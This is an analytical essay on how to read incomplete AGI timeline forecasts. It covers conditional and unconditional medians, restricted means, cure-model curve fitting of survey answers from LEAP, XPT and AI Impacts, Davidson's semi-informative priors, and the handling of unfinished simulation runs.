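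Suppose someone gives "never" a 1% chance. If "never" were a date a million years away, it would add 10,000 years to the mean. A date a billion years away would add 10 million. Since "never" is later than any date we could choose, the mean has no upper limit. Lewis says the mean is infinite if we treat "never" as a point at infinity, and undefined if we take "never" to mean that AGI has no arrival date.

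Any quantile at or below F(cutoff), the probability that the event happens by the cutoff year, has a definite date, whatever the forecaster thinks about later years. The LEAP experts' figures therefore give a date for any quantile up to 80%, although it may need interpolation. Their 90% date is after 2099, if it exists.

Another of Alexander's forecasts has a usable median but no 75% figure. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He declines to give the 75% figure because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

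A forecast with an early cutoff can still give low quantiles, which matter more than the median for some purposes. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that the headline should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, because he regards AGI as an extinction risk and thinks a treaty has to be in place before then. He puts that year at 2026. For the LEAP experts, it would be around 2033 if their 20% for the years up to 2039 is spread evenly. Ignoring the condition would move that date by only about a year and a half, far less than it moves the median.

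Lewis suggests that people may instead mean a conditional mean, which averages only the cases in which AGI ever arrives. We can't calculate this from a partial distribution either, because AGI may arrive after the cutoff in some of those cases. We can calculate the mean for arrivals before the cutoff if we know or assume how the probability is spread within each period. For the LEAP experts, assuming an even spread gives a mean of about 2055.

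A mean that uses the whole forecast is also available. Instead of averaging arrival dates, we average the earlier of the arrival date and the cutoff. Medical statisticians call this a restricted mean. If we measure time from today and the cutoff is c, it equals

E[min(T, c)] = ∫₀ᶜ (1 − F(s)) ds.

The formula works because each moment s before the cutoff c counts towards the average only if AGI hasn't arrived by then, which has probability 1 − F(s). It needs no probabilities for dates after c, and "never" counts the same as any arrival after c.

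This is easy to calculate from the LEAP experts' figures, which divide the probability into five parts of 20%. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the average dates of the first four parts are early 2033, mid-2045, mid-2058 and the end of 2082. The fifth part, the tail, counts as the end of 2099, so the average of all five is about 2064. Without assuming an even spread, the average could be anywhere from 2056 to 2071.

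The 2064 figure is calculated as if AGI in 2100, AGI in 2500 and no AGI at all were the same outcome, so it isn't a predicted arrival date. A later cutoff would also raise it. This kind of figure is more useful for comparing forecasts over the same period. If we draw straight lines between their stated figures, A expects 14 years without AGI between the start of 2031 and the end of 2050, and B expects 8.5.

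Some people think of a timeline as the single most likely date. A reader of Lewis's post commented that they usually do this, and that it tends to make timelines look shorter. The LEAP figures fit this pattern, since the experts' probability per year is highest in 2040–2050, before either median. But a cutoff can hide the most likely date. If an expert assigned 2101 the entire 20% they leave for after 2100, that year would be far more likely than any other.

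### How the design helps respondents and misleads readers

The two-part question is easier for sceptics to answer. In the older survey that Müller and Bostrom describe, anyone who gave "never" more than 10% had no year to write for the 90% mark. In LEAP, the same person can give a low probability in the first part and still say when AGI would come if it came this century. The Institute therefore gets a conditional median from everyone, which the organisers of the LessWrong thread could not have got from unconditional dates. The answers also separate disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century from disagreement about when. One drawback is that sceptics have to estimate a date within a scenario they consider very unlikely.

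Readers can be misled when the year appears without the probability. The Institute's article states the condition in its text, but the heading above it reads "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Someone who sees only the heading will probably take this to mean even odds by 2050, while the experts' figures imply about 40%.

With an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, the mistake is moderate. If the experts had given 10%, with the same conditional years, 2050 could still have appeared in the heading, although their chance of AGI by then would have been 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar form in wave 9. It first asked for the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, according to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The survey then asked for forecasts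 conditional on such an event. If those experts gave an outcome even odds under that condition, its unconditional probability would be about 31%, or more if it could also happen without the event.

A conditional year can get later even when an expert becomes more confident that AGI will arrive. Suppose a good argument persuades an expert with the LEAP figures to move 10 percentage points from "never" to the 2090s. Their chance of AGI before 2100 rises from 80% to 90%, and their probabilities for earlier decades stay the same. But their conditional median moves from 2050 to about 2054, because the condition now includes more late arrivals. A headline that gave only the conditional year would make the expert look more doubtful about AGI.

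Moving the cutoff would have the same effect. If the Institute had asked about AGI before 2200, and the experts had given another 10 percentage points to the extra century, their conditional median would again have been about 2054. In both cases, their chance of AGI by 2050 would still be 40% and their unconditional median 2057 or 2058.

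## Surveys that ask about a few years: fitting a curve past the last answer

Panelists in the LEAP survey named a year, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Other surveys collect only a few points on each person's cumulative probability curve, so the researchers have to draw the rest and decide where the curve goes after the last answer.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, collected such points. For four months, 169 forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and related events, and tried to persuade one another. One question asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Hadshar, in a post written with the Institute, reports these median answers:

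| AGI affirmed by | Superforecasters (27–32 people) | All experts (12–15 people) | Domain experts only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are a poor guide to what the same people would answer today. They can still show what a fitted curve adds. The superforecasters put about 25% of their probability after 2100 and were not asked to divide it.

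### Four curves through the same two answers

Suppose we want the superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2150. One common choice is a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. Its cumulative probability is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here t is the number of years since 2022, λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and k controls its shape. If k is above 1, the hazard rises over time.

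Two answers are enough to determine λ and k. It follows from the formula that −ln(1 − F) equals (t/λ)^k. For the superforecasters, this quantity is 0.229 after 28 years (2050) and 1.378 after 78 years (2100). It grows by a factor of 6.01 while t grows by a factor of 2.79, so k is ln 6.01 / ln 2.79, or about 1.75, and λ is about 65 years. The resulting curve gives AGI a 96% chance of arriving by 2150.

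But the superforecasters may think there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives. To represent this, we can multiply a Weibull curve by 0.8, so that it levels off at 80% instead of 100%. With k at 2.17 and λ at 49 years, the scaled curve passes through the same two points. It gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2150, and the same chance that it arrives by 2500.

These two curves give the same probabilities for 2050 and 2100, so we can't use the answers for those years to choose between them. Other formulas pass through the same points too. The table adds a gamma curve and a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Both eventually reach 100%.

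| Curve through the 2050 and 2100 answers | By 2030 | Median year | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 2.5% | 2075 | 96.2% |
| Gamma | 1.6% | 2074 | 94.5% |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 2072 | 91.8% |
| Weibull levelling off at 80% | 1.5% | 2071 | 80.0% |

The medians are within about four years of one another because the curves must give the same probabilities for 2050 and 2100. After 2100 they can diverge. The ordinary Weibull curve reaches a 90% chance in 2127 and the lognormal curve in 2141, while the Weibull curve that levels off never reaches 90%.

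We haven't yet used the superforecasters' answer for 2030, which was 1.0%, and it seems to offer a way to choose between the curves. The ordinary Weibull curve gives 2.5% for that year, which is too high, but the figure falls as we lower the level at which the curve flattens. When that level is about 76%, the curve matches all three answers. This would suggest that the superforecasters give AGI a 24% chance of never arriving, although they weren't asked about that.

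However, a generalised gamma curve also matches all three answers. This family includes the ordinary Weibull, gamma and lognormal curves as special cases, and it always reaches 100%. The curve that fits the superforecasters' answers gives about a 93% chance of AGI by 2150. So the 24% for "never" came from the choice of formula.

The result also depends on tiny differences in the answer for 2030. If the superforecasters had said 1.5% instead of 1.0%, the Weibull curve would have levelled off at 80%. If they had said 2.5%, it would have risen to 100%. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2.5% chance, and that difference shouldn't determine the forecast of whether AGI will ever be built.

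When the same method is applied to the tournament's experts, the Weibull curve has to level off at almost exactly 85.0%, their figure for 2100, to match their 3.0%, 45.5% and 85.0%. Taken literally, this means the experts think that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2100, it almost certainly never will. It is hard to believe that any of them hold that view.

### Cure models, and why the data can't reveal the cured share

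Medical statisticians call a curve that levels off below 100% a cure model. It allows for patients who will never have the event, such as cancer patients whose disease will never return. In the formula given earlier, F(t) = p × F₀(t), p is the share of patients who will ever relapse, F₀ describes when they relapse, and 1 − p is the cured share.

A long trial can give a good estimate of p. Suppose 30 of 100 patients relapse within five years and nobody relapses in the next fifteen. Because the curve has stayed flat, doctors can reasonably conclude that about 70% of the patients are cured. If the trial had ended after three years, with patients still relapsing, they couldn't have known whether the others were cured or would relapse later.

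More patients would not solve this problem. Suppose the trial ends at time c, when a share F(c) has relapsed. For any p between F(c) and 1, we can set F₀(t) to F(t)/p up to time c and let F₀ climb to 1 afterwards in any way we like. Then p × F₀(t) equals F(t) at every time the doctors observed, so all these values of p fit the data equally well and p is not identifiable. With a million patients, the doctors would know F(c), the lowest possible value of p, very precisely, but p could still be anything from F(c) to 1.

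For the superforecasters, c is 2100 and p can be anything from 74.8% to 100%. For all experts, p can be anything from 85% to 100%. A formula such as the Weibull narrows the range only by assuming a link between the early and late parts of the curve. In medicine, there may be independent reasons to believe in such a link, for example if doctors have followed earlier patients with the same disease for decades, but there are no earlier cases of AGI.

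The 2018 paper that the formula above comes from estimates the cured share in trials with too little follow-up. It uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the far ends of distributions, which avoids choosing a Weibull or gamma curve. The method still assumes that the end of F₀ has a regular shape that can be inferred from the observed part.

The superforecasters' answers resemble data from a trial that ended early. They imply an average hazard of about 1.1% a year in 2031–2050 and 2.3% a year in 2051–2100. In a cure model, the hazard eventually falls towards zero because cured patients make up a growing share of those who haven't relapsed. The superforecasters' average hazard rises between the two periods, but a cure model could still fit if the decline began after 2100 or late in 2051–2100.

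The comparison with medicine is limited. In a trial, p is a share of real patients, some of whom are cured. AGI either arrives or doesn't, so p is a degree of belief that forecasters can report. The tournament's organisers could therefore have learned more about the tail by adding a question about 2200, whereas doctors have to wait.

### How AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves, whereas the example above fitted one curve to the group's median answers.

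*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Some estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when there would be "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

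Each researcher gave three points. Half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for tasks, and 10, 20 and 50 years ahead for occupations. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves at each date, which is a linear pool with equal weights. The pooled curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

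AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 50% year moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio.

| Year of survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
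| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 survey had given 2061 for tasks, so researchers' estimates hardly changed over six years and then changed by 18 years over the next two. The new answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample.

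The figures for occupations depend much more on the fitted curves than the figures for tasks do. In the 2023 survey, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance for tasks at an average of 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between those averages crosses 50% after about 35 years. Grace and colleagues got 34 years for the same group from their gamma curves. Fitting made almost no difference for tasks because the 50% point lay between 20 and 40 years, both of which the survey had asked about.

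For occupations, the average chance was 24.7% within 50 years, the longest period the question asked about. The average of these researchers' probabilities therefore reaches 50% sometime after their last answer, but their answers don't determine when. The other half of the sample named later dates, with a median of 70 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. The published year, 2116, combines the dates that half gave with dates the analysts estimated by fitting curves to the first half's answers.

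A respondent who gave the median answers for occupations in the fixed-years format in 2023 (0%, 2% and 10%) would have left 90% for more than 50 years ahead or never. If we fit a curve through the 2% and the 10%, this person's median is about 142 years ahead with a Weibull curve, 160 with a gamma curve and 229 with a lognormal curve. All three curves give less than 1% within ten years, close to the stated 0%. A Weibull curve that levels off at 20% fits about as well, but it never reaches 50% and so has no median. The survey's procedure would give this person a date in the 22nd century for something they may think will never happen.

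The pooled curve for occupations is even less informative at higher probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, reports that the curve reaches 80% in 2843. Some of that delay comes from researchers who gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. Some of it comes from curves like those of the imaginary respondent, and a reader can't tell from the 2843 figure alone how much each contributes.

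### Does it matter which curve the analysts choose?

Adamczewski first questioned the use of a gamma curve, which the earlier analyses hadn't justified. He knew of no strong argument for any particular family of curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a researcher's points but usually misses the third.

Some of the misses were large. One researcher gave a 90% chance that the event would happen within 150 years, which left 10% for later or never, but the fitted curve left only 0.02%. In Adamczewski's examples of the worst fits, the curve passed close to two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

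He traced this to the way the earlier analyses measured a poor fit. They chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, and this method treats moving from 90% to nearly 100% as no worse than moving from 50% to 60%. But the move from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and in this researcher's case the curve multiplied them by 777. Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, this is

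−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

summed over the three points. It grows without limit as q approaches 1 while p stays below 1, so the fit can't cheaply wipe out someone's remaining doubt. It is the log score that a forecaster with belief p would expect from reporting q.

Adamczewski then refitted the survey with Weibull curves, generalised gamma curves, and a flexible type of his own design that passes through all three points exactly. None of them changed the pooled curve much, and neither did switching to the log loss. He suggests that the bad fits were too few to matter, since most gamma curves came reasonably close to the answers, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small. Pooling the researchers' curves by taking their median instead of their mean did change the results considerably.

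This is good evidence that 2047 doesn't depend on the gamma curve, but weaker evidence about the tail. The Weibull, gamma and generalised gamma families all eventually reach 100%, and Adamczewski doesn't report a test with curves that level off below that. In the superforecasters' example, the three curves that reach 100% differ by less than five points in 2150, but the one that levels off is 12 points below the lowest of them. So swapping one standard family for another can make the tail look much more certain than it is.

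A useful test, not yet run, would be to refit every fixed-years response twice, once with curves that level off at the highest probability the person gave and once with curves that reach 100%. Both pooled curves would stay close to the answers up to the last year in the survey. For tasks, the 50% year for the fixed-years half of the sample would barely change. For occupations, the pooled curve that levels off would stay near 25% forever, so this half would have no 50% year.

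### The case for fitting a curve anyway

AI Impacts has practical reasons to fit curves. Half of its respondents gave probabilities and the other half gave dates, which can't be averaged together until a full curve puts them in the same form. The survey also asks about a fixed number of years from the day it is taken, so "within 20 years" meant 2043 in 2023 and 2044 in 2024. Checking whether researchers changed their minds about 2043 therefore requires interpolating at least one set of answers.

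Inside the range of the answers, the errors from interpolation are small compared with other problems. In 2023, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years reached a 50% chance for tasks after 34 years, and those who gave dates reached it after 17. The gap isn't a product of the fitting, because Adamczewski found the same effect in the raw answers for individual occupations. It had appeared in the 2022 survey too, with 46 years against 29, as *2022 ai expert survey results* reports. The tasks and occupations questions should also have had similar answers, since any occupation consists of tasks, but the pooled dates in 2023 were almost 70 years apart. (Only the tasks question told researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupations question came after several about particular jobs.)

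The tournament's results are just as sensitive to wording. In a survey after it ended, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, while the four curves in the table give 45% to 49%. The choice between Weibull and gamma hardly matters next to that gap. No curve through the superforecasters' tournament answers could give 13% for 2070, because they had already given 20.5% for 2050. The later survey defined AGI by its ability to replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree, and more superforecasters answered it.

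The argument against fitting is that the curve may not show the respondent's own opinion. The researchers surveyed gave only numbers and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curves that analysts later drew for them, so they had no chance to object. Forecasters in the LessWrong thread saw the curves they were publishing, so Dettmers could correct his. The report on the 2022 survey calls its individual curves "attempted reconstructions" of people's probabilities. That is a good description of the part between the answers, but there is nothing to reconstruct beyond the last answer.

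A fitted curve is therefore reasonable up to the last year in the question, but misleading after it unless the analysts label that part as their own assumption. For the superforecasters, a chart could show a solid line to 2100 and, beside it, the remaining 25% probability. Someone who needs a figure for 2150 could then quote a range of 74.8% to 100%, which follows from the answers without any assumption about how the remaining probability is spread after 2100.

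Adamczewski advises against reporting a single 50% year. He suggests saying that experts think it 20% likely that all tasks or occupations will be automatable by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. These dates combine the two questions and use the median of the researchers' curves. Two dates convey the uncertainty better than one, but 2103 is decades later than any year in the fixed-years questions, which ended in 2063 for tasks and 2073 for occupations. It would be safer to report the probabilities for two years that the survey asked about.

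Better still, a survey can ask about the tail. The tournament did this in another question, about when a single AI system would pass a long adversarial Turing test and several other tests. It asked for the years by which forecasters were 5%, 50% and 95% confident this would happen, and the superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120. The forecasters gave the 95% date themselves, so no analyst had to extrapolate it. But as with other questions that ask for dates, someone who thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it will never happen can't give a 95% date.

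A separate question about "never" would help only if it asked for a probability. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 3.9% said that AGI cannot be achieved, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A researcher who gives AGI a 30% chance of never arriving could truthfully have chosen one of the dates instead, so we can't use the share who chose "cannot be achieved" to decide where a fitted curve should level off.

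## Models that end early: yearly hazards and simulations with a last year

Survey analysts who fit a curve have to choose its shape for the years after the last answer. Forecasters can avoid that choice by estimating the chance that AGI arrives in the first period, then the chance that it arrives in each following period if it hasn't arrived already, for as many periods as they like. Stopping early doesn't change the estimates they have already made.

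Each of these chances is a hazard. AGI is still absent at the cutoff only if it failed to arrive in every period, so for hazards h₁ to hₙ

F(cutoff) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

Forecaster A gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 30% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Her hazard for the period up to 2030 is 10%. That leaves 90% of her probability, of which 20 points are on 2031–2040, so her hazard for that decade is 20/90, or about 22%. By the end of 2040 she has 70% left, so her hazard for 2041–2050 is 20/70, or about 29%. Multiplying the chances of no AGI in the three periods gives 0.9 × 0.778 × 0.714 = 0.5, so her tail mass is 50%. The same calculation with B's hazards of 30%, 43% and 50% gives his tail mass of 20%.

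A puts 20% on each of the last two decades, but her hazard is higher in the second because the same 20 points are a larger share of the remaining probability if AGI hasn't arrived by 2041. If each decade's hazard is spread evenly over its years, it is about 2.5% a year in the 2030s and 3.3% in the 2040s.

### Davidson's 2021 forecast

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) builds a forecast from yearly hazards. Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research effort and computation had gone into AI and whether anybody had built AGI. He asked what that person should believe at the start of 2021.

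In the simplest version, every year since the Dartmouth conference is a trial that succeeds if AGI arrives. All trials have the same chance of success, but nobody knows what it is, so each failure is a reason to lower the estimate. Laplace devised a rule for such cases when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(n + 2). There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the hazard is 1/66 for 2021, 1/67 for 2022, and so on. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is

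65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That is about 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, explains why he rejected this answer. With no failures yet, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 in the formula with a larger number, m. The chance of success in the first year is then 1/m, which he calls the first-trial probability, and after n failures the hazard is 1/(n + m). The same cancellation gives a simple formula for the chance of AGI in the next k years:

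k / (n + m + k − 1).

With m at 300, the chance for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. With m at 100 it is 8.9%, and with m at 1,000 it is 1.5%.

Most of the forecast therefore depends on m, which Davidson estimated from history. Scientific fields have often achieved very ambitious goals within decades, so he wanted at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first 50 years of trying, which means m can't be much above 1,000. He also counted only two technological developments that transformed work and society as much as AGI might, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. After allowing for faster technological progress in modern times, he took this as a reason to keep m at least 100. He settled on about 300 and called these judgements highly subjective.

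Davidson also defined trials by research effort, which may matter more than the calendar. Each trial was a fixed percentage increase in all the AI research done so far, set so that a typical field, growing at about 4% a year, gets one trial a year. AI research was growing at about 11%, which gives roughly two and a half trials a year. That makes about 159 failures by 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036, and the formula gives a probability of 40/498, or 8%. Trials based on the computation used to train AI systems gave a higher central estimate, 15%, because spending on computation was growing even faster.

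His overall forecast is a weighted average. He began with 30% of the weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifted weight away from the versions in which AGI would probably have arrived by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs that he found plausible, the figures ranged from 1% to 18% for 2036 and from 5% to 35% for 2100.

Even Davidson's forecast to 2100 leaves an 80% probability that AGI arrives later or never. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains the method, lists about 2044 as the year by which Davidson's probability reaches 10%, and ">2100" for both 50% and 90%.

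### Why the forecast for 2036 doesn't depend on the distant future

Davidson chose 2036 mainly because Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The formula works for any number of years, but its answer for 2500 would have depended on details that hardly affect the answer for 2036.

One such detail is how fast failure should lower the estimate. Davidson controls this with a number he calls virtual successes, v, which makes the hazard 1/(m + n/v). In Laplace's rule, v is 1. With a larger v, each failure lowers the estimate less. In Epoch AI's example, a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and sees 100 failures falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. The table uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 throughout. Its last column shows the probability that someone in 1956 should have given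 to 10,000 years of effort failing.

| How failure changes the hazard | AGI by 2036, if none by 2020 | No AGI after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.2% | almost 0% |
| 1 virtual success | 4.2% | 3% |
| 0.5 virtual successes | 3.6% | 12% |

The figures for 2036 differ by less than two percentage points, while the tails range from nothing to 12%.

Forecasts for the far future also depend on how much research people will do. An appendix to the Open Philanthropy report bases its trials on research effort and assumes that the number of AI researchers grows until 2100, then stays constant. The chance of no AGI after 10,000 years is then 51% if the number grows by 4.3% a year, and 32% if it grows by 12.9%. An estimate for 2036 requires a forecast of researcher numbers only up to 2036.

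A more serious objection is that AGI probably requires many steps in sequence, so the chance of success can't have been the same every year since 1956. Davidson tested a model with several sequential steps, choosing its inputs to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years as the simpler model. After about 50 years of effort, the yearly hazards in the two models were within a factor of two of each other. They agree partly because the sequential model includes no information about how many steps researchers have already completed, so it allows that only one might remain.

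The 8% is now out of date. Davidson warned at the time that his method excluded evidence about how good AI systems were and how fast they were improving. That evidence has changed greatly since 2020. The LEAP experts' answers from 2026 imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. A recent distribution from Kokotajlo, who took part in the LessWrong thread and later led the scenario *AI 2027*, implies a 76% chance of transformative AI by January 2037, almost exactly Davidson's date. These forecasts use different definitions, but the gap between 8% and 76% is too large for definitions alone to explain. Much of it must come from evidence that Davidson deliberately excluded.

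### "After that we don't know"

A footnote to the Open Philanthropy report mentions someone who can see that AGI won't arrive in the next six years, "but after that we don't know". A person in 2021 might have reached this view by looking at the AI systems of the day. Davidson says the analysis extends easily to such beliefs.

The method counts the ruled-out years as failures in advance. Their hazards become zero, and the hazards for later years stay the same, because each is already conditional on every earlier year ending without AGI. In the calendar-year version with m at 300, ruling out 2021–2026 leaves ten years until the end of 2036, so the formula gives 10/379, or 2.6%, instead of 4.2%.

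Davidson recalculated his full forecast assuming that AGI could not arrive by the end of 2025, and his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. The same calculation applies to someone who ruled nothing out in 2021 but then saw 2025 end without AGI as Davidson defined it. His original inputs therefore now imply 4.6%, without any evidence about current systems.

In this example, "we don't know" means falling back on the general rule, which still gives a hazard of 1/370 for 2027 and a slightly lower one for 2028. Forecaster A, by contrast, gives no hazard for the years after 2050. We could fill the gap with Davidson's rule, which gives a hazard of 1/394, or 0.25%, for 2051 with m at 300. But her own hazard in the 2040s is about 3.3% a year, so it would be strange to assume that she expects a thirteenfold drop in 2051.

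### Updating a partial distribution as years pass

Suppose 2030 ends without AGI, and A learns nothing else that bears on the question. Her new probability for any later year t is

(F(t) − F(2030)) / (1 − F(2030)).

For 2040 this is (30 − 10)/90, or about 22%, and for 2050 it is about 44%, as in the earlier pooling example. Her later-or-never probability rises from 50% to about 56%, because the probability of every remaining outcome is divided by 0.9.

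The update is even easier with hazards, because we only have to delete the first factor from the product. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 1 − 0.778 × 0.714, or 44%.

This calculation requires the tail mass. The 90% in the denominator consists of 20% for the 2030s, 20% for the 2040s and 50% for later or never. Without the 50%, A would have only 40% left at the end of 2030, and the update would give her a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and certainty by 2050. But we don't need to know how she divides the 50% among the years after 2050 and never, because all of it is consistent with no AGI by 2030 and so grows by the same factor.

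If 2040 also passes without AGI, her chance for 2050 falls to 20/70, or 29%, and her chance for "later or never" rises to 71%. If 2050 passes too, "later or never" rises to 100%, and her forecast is of no further use until she divides that outcome.

Davidson uses a partial distribution of this kind in one part of his report, with computation in place of time. He gives an 80% probability that AGI requires between about 10²¹ operations, his lower limit, and the amount of computation he estimates evolution used, which is 20 factors of ten larger. He spreads that 80% evenly over the range, 4% for each factor of ten. He assigns the other 20% to more computation than evolution used, without dividing it among larger amounts.

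By 2020, AI developers had covered 2.7 of the 20 factors without reaching AGI. This rules out 2.7 × 4%, or about 11%, of the probability, and dividing by the remaining 89% raises the probability for each later factor from 4% to about 4.5%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 15% if developers cover another 3.3 factors by that year, and 28% if they cover another 6.3. The 20% that was not divided among the factors rises to about 22%, and Davidson doesn't have to specify how much computation AGI would take if it needs more than evolution did.

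The same update works for Kokotajlo's forecast. The current US presidential term ends in January 2029. His distribution implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during this term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. If the current term ends without it, the probability for the next term rises from 35% to 35/72, or 49%. If that term also passes without it, the probability for the following one is 13/37, or 35%.

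When combining hazards, it is easy to overstate the total probability by using the first trial's hazard for every later trial. Davidson imagines a button that either has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or never makes one. A person called Alex thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so the chance of a sound at the first press is 25%. If Alex used 25% for every press, the chance of at least one sound in three presses would be 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, which is too high because Alex gives only a 50% chance that the button can make a sound at all.

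Alex's mistake was that silence should have made him more inclined to think the button was dead. The correct hazards are 25%, 17% and 10%, and the chance of a sound in three presses is 44%. For the same reason, we shouldn't give A's and B's hazards equal weight in every decade. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, we should trust A a little more than B in the next decade. Averaging the hazards equally would give a 67% chance of AGI by 2050, whereas averaging A's and B's probabilities gives 65%.

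### Simulations that stop before the milestone

Some forecasters use a computer simulation instead of a formula. For each run, they draw values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast AI systems improve and how much those systems speed up AI research. The program simulates AI progress month by month and records when AI reaches a milestone. After thousands of runs, the share that reached the milestone by a given date is the estimate of F for that date.

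A simulation has to stop at some last year, and some runs will not have reached the milestone by then. These unfinished runs are right-censored, and they should be kept in the total and ranked after every finished run. If more than half the runs are unfinished, the median is later than the last year.

Dropping the unfinished runs makes the milestone look closer. Suppose 1,000 runs end in 2050 and reproduce A's figures, so that 100 finish by 2030, another 200 by 2040 and another 200 by 2050. The median of all 1,000 runs is the end of 2050. If the analyst keeps only the 500 finished runs, the median is the 250th run, which finishes in the middle of 2038 if arrivals are spread evenly within each decade. That is about 12 years earlier. The table repeats the calculation for B and for the sceptic who gives AGI only a 5% chance by 2050.

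| Forecast reproduced | Unfinished runs | Median of all runs | Median of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | end of 2050 | mid-2038 |
| B | 200 | 2037 | 2034 |
| Sceptic | 950 | after 2050 or never | mid-2038 |

Dropping unfinished runs is another way of renormalising, so the sceptic gets the same median as A. Labelling the result "median arrival date" on a chart would mislead almost every reader.

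Analysts could also record each unfinished run as if it had reached the milestone in the last year, which distorts the results less. The three medians in the table stay correct as long as readers understand that the sceptic's "2050" means "2050 or later". But the date for a 90% chance becomes 2050 for all three forecasts, even though none gives AGI more than an 80% chance by then.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, include upper dates of both kinds. For one set of advanced capabilities, Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to "after 2050". The upper end of such an interval is normally the date by which the forecaster sees a 90% chance of arrival, so he leaves at least 10% for later than 2050 or never. If he had removed the cases in which the capabilities hadn't arrived by 2050, no percentile could have been "after 2050".

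For artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the project gives dates instead. Kokotajlo's 80% interval is 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's is 2028 to 2165. These upper dates are stronger claims than "after 2050", which would be correct even if the remaining probability were all on 2051 or all on never. A 90% chance of superintelligence by 2195 implies at most a 10% chance that it never arrives. The 2195 date also depends on what happens if AI progress is slow for more than a century.

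More runs would not distinguish between those possibilities, just as enrolling more patients in a short trial doesn't reveal what share are cured. Unlike survey analysts, modellers can examine the unfinished runs. If most of them are a year or two short of the milestone in 2050, the tail probably falls in the early 2050s. If progress has stalled in most of them, extending the simulation past 2050 will change little.

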